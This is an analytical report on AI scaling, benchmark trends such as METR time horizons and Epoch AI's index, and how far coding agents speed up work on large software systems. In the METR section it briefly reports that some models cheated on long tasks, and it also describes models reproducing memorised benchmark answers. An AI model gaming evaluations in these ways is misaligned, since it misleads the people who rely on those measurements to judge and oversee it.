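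The other reply is that researchers devised the smooth measures after the jumps were known. Finding the right measure for a complex task beforehand is much harder, so showing that an old jump was predictable does not mean anyone can predict the next one.

The two papers agreed more than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". The US House science committee overstated the case when it wrote that statistical analysis had debunked their work.

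The dispute was still open in October 2026, when the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* counted emergent abilities among the most interesting results of scaling but noted that their suddenness was contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump still appears when the measure or prompt changes and researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

The leap that Baherwani and colleagues observed in Pythia meets this standard fairly well. They measured the probability of the right answer, which varies continuously, so the leap was not produced by a pass mark. They also identified the internal change behind it. But the leap happened during training. Networks of different sizes differed in how often and how early they learned the task, so the result is much weaker evidence for a jump at a particular size.

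### One large transition or many small ones?

Theory does not identify a size at which neural networks in general would change abruptly. Researchers can estimate a size threshold in some cases, as Song and Ye did for modular division, but each threshold applies to one task and depends on the amount of data. For language models, the quantization model and the experiments on training make it more likely that many small gains occur suddenly at different sizes and together produce smooth overall improvement.

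One large transition would require many abilities to depend on the same missing part. Induction heads come fairly close to this, since many kinds of pattern-following rely on them, but they already form in networks that are tiny by today's standards. The ability to correct mistakes reliably could play a similar role in software, because it would improve almost every long task at once. This ability might come from a new design or training method as easily as from greater size, and no scaling law gives the size at which it would appear.

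## Has recent AI progress come in jumps, and did size cause them?

Developers have kept building larger networks, and their results might still show a jump that theory cannot predict. Individual tests are poorly suited to detecting one, because once the best models answer nearly every question, their scores can hardly rise even if the models improve. Two measures take longer to reach this limit. The research group Epoch AI merges many tests into one index, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person.

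### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. Epoch AI works out how hard each test is by comparing the results of models tested on several of them. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second is harder. Epoch AI can then place a model on the scale even if it was tested only on the second.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index built from mathematics tests. The chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

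1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty then has an even chance. A model three units better has a 95% chance, and one four units better has 98%. Easy questions barely separate strong models, so the index needs a steady supply of harder ones.

The scale is defined so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126.2 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Points are not a natural unit, so ten points near the top may not be the same improvement as ten points near the bottom. A bend in the curve could therefore come partly from the scale itself.

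### Rating models by the length of a task

METR introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

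1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many of the results behind its average were therefore all-or-nothing, as one would expect from the quantization model.

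From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth has since sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for models since 2023 gives 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original pace.

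The horizons of individual models are much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Some models also cheated. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

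These errors affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The main exception would be if METR had given the harder tasks to faster people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

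A jump between two successive models is therefore the hardest thing to establish from this record. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, was such a jump. In AI Impacts' terms, that would be a discontinuity of about six months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could put the model's horizon only at "at least" 16 hours, because its tasks could not measure longer horizons.

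In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Presenting the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that progress was also becoming harder to measure, which by then was true of the whole series. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Performance on test tasks also differs from performance on real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% reliability, extrapolations from the index gave horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work.

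### The break of 2024

To test for a break, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record. These included a single straight line, smooth curves that steepen, and two separate lines for two kinds of model. Epoch AI checked how well each curve predicted results over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the check. Predicting later results is a fairer test than matching past ones, because a flexible curve can match almost any past record.

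The two kinds of model were reasoning models and all others. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures Epoch AI tried (its index, METR's horizon and the mathematics index).

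Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their trend line stood at 137.3, about 4.7 points above the line for other models. That jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. By June 2026, the trend line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the old one would have been, and nearly three-quarters of that lead came from the faster pace rather than the initial jump.

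The date of the change is less certain than the release of o1 suggests. An earlier Epoch AI analysis looked for a single point at which the pace changed. It put the break in the index in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October. If two lines have to meet at the break, a sudden jump will make the estimated date too early. The two lines in the later analysis, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024. Epoch AI also cautions that a real acceleration may be more continuous than a method with one breakpoint assumes.

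Several smooth curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the data do not rule out a gradual speed-up. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but its record covers just a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

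Progress may have accelerated a second time from late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research.

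Epoch AI's public data are ambiguous about whether recent progress came in jumps. The record score rose by 7.6 points between December 2024 and October 2025 and by 12.2 in the next eight months, but after that no model beat Claude Fable 5 before the data end in September. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one strong result from 2026 might come from an unusually large rise in training compute that developers can't sustain. If so, the result would be a gain from scale, but a single result can't establish a break in the trend.

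### What larger networks gained

Companies often release several sizes of one model on the same day, which gives a more direct test of size than the record of the best models. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes in September 2024. The table gives their scores on Epoch AI's index and the points gained for each doubling of size:

| Parameters | Score | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
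| 0.5 billion | 87.3 | – |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 billion | 107.2 | 4.9 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 | 4.5 |
| 14 billion | 116.1 | 3.3 |
| 32 billion | 119.2 | 2.6 |

Every larger network scored higher, but each doubling added less than the one before. A general threshold in this range should have produced a sudden large gain at some size. The smallest network's score is very uncertain, so the 9.5 points per doubling calculated from it should not count as such a gain. Meta's Llama 3.1, which extends the comparison to larger networks, scored 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. It gained 3.2 points per doubling between the first two sizes and 1.4 between the last two. These results do not rule out a threshold at sizes that only the leading companies have tried.

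GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best case at the top of the range. It was larger than its predecessors and had no reasoning training. It scored 137.6, a record for models without such training but only about two points above their trend. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that scored 141.8. OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7 in December, and its o3 reached 147.1 in April.

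OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5. Willison (2025) recorded a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Comparing the two models is still imperfect because the companies have different data and methods.

Some releases allow comparisons between models whose networks are the same size. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its reasoning model R1 by further training the network behind its V3 model. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 network with 235 billion parameters. The reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other 139.0. Both gaps are slightly larger than the jump in the overall trend in 2024.

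A new training method can produce a jump without a larger network. Size may still help, because reasoning training starts from an existing network and may achieve more with a better one. A reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have been a much better test of this, but OpenAI never released one.

Other large training runs also produced no obvious jump in ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more text than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI's algorithms were worse than its rivals'. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps.

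### Prediction error and ability

The best models' scores can rise without much change in prediction error, the quantity that scaling laws describe. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' errors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in error between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar errors, but their index scores are 21 points apart.

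Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. If so, the index could jump in 2024 while the formulas for prediction error stayed smooth because the jump came from a part of training that the formulas leave out.

Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and its error had fallen a lot by GPT-6.2. Larger networks may have contributed to this, but the published errors do not separate the effect of size from that of better methods. The record-setting versions of GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all scored within two points of the existing trend on the index, so the progress in pretraining did not cause a visible jump at first. The index data end before GPT-6.

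The error series may be misleading. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units, which can alter the measured error, and it had little unseen text to test them on. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted that it was.

### Hardware and algorithms

Jared Kaplan, who worked on the first scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of the growth in capability in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated their compute.

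By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of text, so 10^26 operations would train a trillion-parameter network on about 17 trillion units. Kaplan's account is first-hand but covers only one company. Given that account, it is hard to attribute Anthropic's gains in 2026 mainly to a great increase in scale.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms were improving. They placed models from different years on the common scale behind Epoch AI's index, then estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given score fell. They found that efficiency rose about sixfold a year, so a developer could match last year's result with about a sixth of the compute.

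Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = operations used × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. A year later, its next model performs as well as the old methods would have with ten times as many operations. If the company's methods became six times as efficient in that year, it needed only 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times as many operations. The total is 8.3 × 10^25, which is still below 10^26.

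Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the gain are calculated with logarithms. Algorithms account for log 6 / log 10, or 78%, and additional computation on hardware for the other 22%. The shares depend on how fast the company expands. If effective compute had risen a hundredfold with the same gain in efficiency, algorithms would account for only 39%. *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that algorithms account for 60 to 80% of overall AI progress.

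This calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is often false. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as the old one in a small network but a tenth as many in a large one. A company that adopts the design and builds the large network saves nine-tenths of the operations, and no unique share of that saving is due to the design or to the size. Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may therefore exist only because networks grew.

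Companies also use compute to search for better algorithms. According to Transformer, they use a great deal of it on experiments to find the best way to train a model before committing to a long run. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A count of the operations in the final training run excludes these experiments. If chips stopped improving, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, even if the final runs stayed small. But the better methods that experiments find can raise capability in a network no larger than the last one. The compute experiments need is therefore a reason to expect progress to depend on hardware, but it isn't evidence that a network changes abruptly at some size.

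## What can today's networks do with large software systems?

A higher score on an index doesn't show that a large system has become cheaper to build or change. That depends on how well coding agents write new programs, change existing ones and maintain a system for years. Agents are best at writing new programs, especially when they have an exact specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check the program against.

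### Building new programs

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a test that researchers at Berkeley released in December 2026. The researchers took the code behind 48 published computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that worked better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks, two Gemini 4 models on 26 each and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

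These results are impressive, but each task had a measurable goal and the surrounding code was already in place. Sherry and Thompson also found that methods for such exactly stated problems had often improved as fast as hardware already.

Agents can write whole programs too. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had built an operating system from scratch. Operating systems range from Wirth's Oberon, with a core of under 200 kilobytes, to Linux, which has millions of lines of code, so the achievement is hard to judge without details.

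An earlier and better-documented example is a compiler for the language C. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it in parallel. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux kernel. This cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. Carlini left writing the compiler to the agents but put a lot of effort into the tests and into organizing the agents' work. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug in compiling Linux, he had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files so that each agent could debug the new compiler on different ones.

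C suits this method unusually well because it has a published standard and large collections of tests, and GCC can supply the right answer in doubtful cases. A bank that wants a new lending system has nothing like this to check the code against.

The compiler still had serious faults. It needed GCC's help to produce the code that starts Linux on PC processors, and the programs it compiled were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove such limitations, but after two weeks the agents' new features and repairs were frequently breaking things that already worked, a difficulty human programmers also face in large systems.

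A month earlier, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, had used hundreds of agents to write a web browser. They produced more than a million lines in about a week, ten times as many as the compiler has, but at first, outside developers who tried the published code couldn't compile it. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to what agents have achieved.

### Changes that a maintainer would accept

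Most programmers who work on large systems change code that somebody else wrote. A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the program. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether maintainers would merge an AI's work.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version of FrontierCode in June, with 150 tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains the procedure. An agent receives a copy of a real open-source project and a description of one problem, then works on the problem alone. Grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's criteria, such as whether the change breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

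In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks. More than 20 open-source developers wrote them for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Compared with version 1.1, the model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, in codebases that are 25% larger.

FrontierCode's instructions also leave more unsaid than those in most coding tests, and are closer to an informal request from a colleague. If they mention a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. It should also reuse the project's existing code where it can and write tests that would catch real mistakes. By contrast, a task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, and specifies which features to leave out and that the new version must run 5,000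 times as fast.

Some of the criteria are blocking, which means that an attempt scores zero if it fails any of them. Other attempts earn a weighted share of the points. The overall score is therefore

score = (share of attempts that pass all blocking criteria) × (average score of those attempts)

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result among the models compared in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At least 49.1% of its attempts must have passed all the blocking criteria. If the passing attempts averaged 80% of the points, 61% passed. So the model probably made a basically acceptable change in at least half its attempts, but someone would still have had to check which changes were acceptable.

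The harder version also separated the models much more clearly:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall, as a share of the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

Part of the reason may be that version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria. Suppose the number per task rises from 10 to 14, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. A model that meets 95% of the criteria would pass 60% of tasks with 10 criteria and 49% of tasks with 14. A model that meets 90% would drop from 35% to 23%, a much larger proportional fall. Small differences in reliability therefore matter more as changes get larger and have to satisfy more requirements.

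FrontierCode may also be stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found cases that the original had overlooked. A good human programmer might therefore also score well below 100%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents, but it concludes that this kind of work "remains far from solved".

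### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Until early 2026, AI companies mostly reported their progress in programming with an older test, SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, and succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function named *get_annotation*.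 Others checked repairs that the description hadn't asked for. One description asked for a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests also checked two others that the original programmer had made at the same time.

About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that could solve none of these honestly could score at most about 84%, barely above the record. The slowdown in scores therefore did not show that models had stopped improving.

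Some models could also reproduce memorized answers, since the projects are public and their code was in the training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the model had memorized from a later version's release notes that the solution needed an option called *edit_only*. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of human fixes, sometimes word for word.

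High scores on SWE-bench Verified partly reflected memorization, and bad tests caused many of the remaining failures. The benchmark also gave no credit for code that was easy to maintain. The large early gains are still evidence that models got much better at small repairs, but the scores can't show whether that progress continued in 2026.

### Migrations and old code

According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Claude Fable 5 completed a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day, work that would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. That reduction, from at least 40 working days to one, is far larger than the tenfold cut in labour that would end the stagnation if it applied to all work on large systems.

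A migration typically replaces an old tool or convention throughout a program while leaving the program's behaviour much the same. The old version therefore serves as a specification, and the agent can repeat similar changes many times. If such work took up a tenth of a company's programming effort, then by Brooks's arithmetic eliminating it would raise productivity by only 11%. The two-month figure is also an estimate of work that nobody did, and it comes from a customer whose experience Anthropic chose to publicise.

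But the time saved may understate the benefit. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Companies often keep outdated code because replacing it costs too much, so a cheap migration can remove code that would have slowed every later change.

The results with old scientific software are less spectacular. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases. Small teams wrote many research tools for a single paper, without time for proper testing, and whole fields now depend on them. Agents could update these tools and make them faster, but they couldn't judge whether the science was right, so much of the work shifted from writing code to checking results.

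### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Benchmarks leave out much of what happens in a real organisation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its researchers used coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
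|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A doubling in seven months is close to what steady growth would produce, so it needn't mean a sudden advance. In March, the odds of success halved when tasks became twice as long, which is what METR's formula gives when β is 1. If the time horizon doubled every 129 days, it would grow about 3.2-fold in seven months, and so would the odds. This would raise the success rates to 49% and 32%, very near the October figures. The match is rough, and results from two dates can't show whether growth was steady between them.

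OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suited them, and understate it if researchers began handing over harder tasks of the same length.

Agents' success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, they completed 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the other 75% as failures, but agents may have finished some of those tasks after a person stepped in, which could still have saved time.

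The gap is plausible because an agent that monitors a training run can report a problem without changing the system, while serving code has to be fast and work with many other components. A general measure of success, such as the 46%, can therefore hide how little of the hardest engineering work agents do without help.

Using agents this heavily is also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but another company might, and the price of the AI could then offset much of what that company saved on labour. Prices are falling, though. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per unit of text than its predecessor.

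People outside the laboratories are also handing over longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This shows growing trust or ambition, but it doesn't show how many of those tasks Codex completed.

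### Do developers finish sooner?

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment from November that compared two models. All participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for further training of a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

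Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model caused the gain. But the pilot covered only one task, whose result a computer could measure, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. It also compared two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people worked with either model than without AI.

The effect on whole companies appears to be smaller than the effect on coding. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI assistants and agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at recent adopters with changes at other companies over the same period. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to the companies' software output.

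With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which other programmers check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose a change used to take six hours to write and two to review. If an agent halves the writing time but review takes three hours, the total falls from eight hours to six, which makes the whole process only a third more productive.

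The study is unusually large and follows real work. Its main weakness is that companies chose when to adopt the tools, and those that adopted early might have improved for other reasons. Comparing changes over time accounts for stable differences between companies, but not for a new manager or a reorganisation that came at the same time as the AI.

Earlier in the year, METR had trouble measuring the effect of AI on individual developers, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In an experiment that began in August 2025, developers were supposed to do some tasks with AI and others without it, but more and more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from it were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would underestimate the benefit.

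This effect can be large. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 50% of their time and the others none, so that the average saving is 25%. If four out of five developers who benefit refuse to take part, the experiment will find an average saving of about 8%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. Becker and colleagues therefore considered the new data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

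The experiment was a follow-up to METR's best-known trial, which ran from February to June 2025. In that trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

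That result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. A weak assistant is also least useful to an expert who knows the project thoroughly. The result is still a useful warning about surveys, since the developers were wrong about even the direction of the effect. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents. That answer shows how much people value the agents, but it doesn't measure productivity.

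### The health of agent-written code

Large systems often last for decades, but Codex only came out in April 2025, as Johnston and colleagues note. No such agent can yet have maintained a system for many years, so researchers have to rely on early signs of trouble, such as complexity, duplicated code and repeated revisions.

The increase in revisions that Chen and Stratton found is one such sign, but it may also mean that reviewers are catching more faults. In that case, the code that finally enters the system may be no worse than before, and developers do the extra work during review rather than in later repairs.

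In 2025 Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared open-source projects on GitHub that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. Adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase faded after about two months. Warnings from programs that check code for likely faults rose by about 30% and the complexity of the code by about 40%, and both stayed high. The researchers found that this build-up of warnings and complexity was a major cause of the later slowdown.

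If this pattern held in general, agents would speed up the growth in complexity that Lehman's law describes, and could leave large systems harder to change than before. But the projects adopted Cursor when its models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and many open-source projects have no one with time to clean up their code. A better agent could also do this cleanup if asked.

Evidence on duplication is weaker. GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code, studied 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024. Copied lines rose from 8.3% of changes in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. Over the same period, moved lines, a sign that programmers are reorganising existing code, fell from about a quarter to less than a tenth. In the copying model of software growth, more copying and less removal of links would push a program towards a tangle. However, GitClear didn't know which lines AI had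 written, so other changes in programming could explain part of the trend. The figures also end before agents became common.

FrontierCode tests for some of these habits by rewarding agents that reuse existing code. But each task ends after a single change. An agent could make a hundred changes that each look acceptable and still leave the system worse, because small additions to complexity accumulate. A better test would have one agent make several years' worth of changes to a system and measure whether the later ones took more work.

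### Which part of the stagnation has eased?

Writing code takes far less labour than it did where somebody can specify the result exactly. In some cases, such as compilers and uniform migrations, the labour has probably fallen more than tenfold. For ordinary changes to large systems, the evidence supports a smaller gain, because people still have to state what they want, check the result and step in when an agent fails. No study has shown that large systems have become easier to keep in good order, and the best early evidence suggests that they have become harder.

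The strongest candidate for a sudden improvement is the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The Decoder reports that it scored 29.3% on the original FrontierCode, more than double Claude Opus 4.8's 13.4%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, it scored 80.3%, about a sixth higher than Opus 4.8's 69.2%. Because FrontierCode's blocking criteria are all-or-nothing, a modest gain in reliability could explain much of the larger rise on that test. Neither comparison shows whether the newer network was larger or whether size caused the improvement.

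Carlini's experience with compilers suggests that agents have improved in a series of smaller steps, with no single release making them good at software in general. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 could write one that passed large collections of tests but couldn't compile real large projects, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux.

Several gains in quick succession could still count as a discontinuity because software had been improving so slowly. If all programming work sped up 1.8-fold, as the task in METR's pilot did, the gain would equal about five years of progress at the rate Jones estimated for COBOL. Two such gains in eight months would equal about ten years of progress, which AI Impacts would classify as a moderate discontinuity, even if neither release was a large jump by itself.

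## Would better networks remove the limits on software or move them?

If writing code takes 30% of a large project's effort, then by Brooks's arithmetic, coding agents that reduced that effort to almost nothing would let the project go at most 1.43 times as fast (1/0.7). To come near the tenfold gain that would end the stagnation, agents would have to take over most of the other work too.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

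A hypothetical project spends 15% of its effort deciding what to build, 15% designing it, 30% writing code, 25% testing, 10% reviewing changes and 5% getting people to use the result.

| Work that agents do at no cost | Effort left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Writing code and design | 55% | 1.8 times |
| Writing code, design and testing | 30% | 3.3 times |
| Writing code, design, testing and review | 20% | 5 times |

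Automating a task speeds up development more when less other work remains. Review is a tenth of the original effort, but removing it last raises the speed-up from 3.3 times to 5 times. Agents that took over tasks at a steady rate could bring slow progress for years and very fast progress at the end. A tenfold speed-up would still require halving the work of deciding what to build and getting people to use it.

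Surveys of how developers spend their week suggest that eliminating coding time would achieve even less. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, coding took about 11% of the week, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. If only coding took no time, these developers would work 1.12 times as fast. If agents also did all the debugging, design and review, they would work 1.45 times as fast. But the result depends heavily on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites another survey that put coding at more than 60% of working time by including activities such as debugging and refactoring. Eliminating all of that work would make developers at least 2.5 times as fast.

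The formula holds the rest of the work fixed, which probably overstates the time that would still go to meetings. If three developers with agents could do the work of ten, the number of pairs who may need to coordinate would fall from 45 to 3, and many meetings would disappear.

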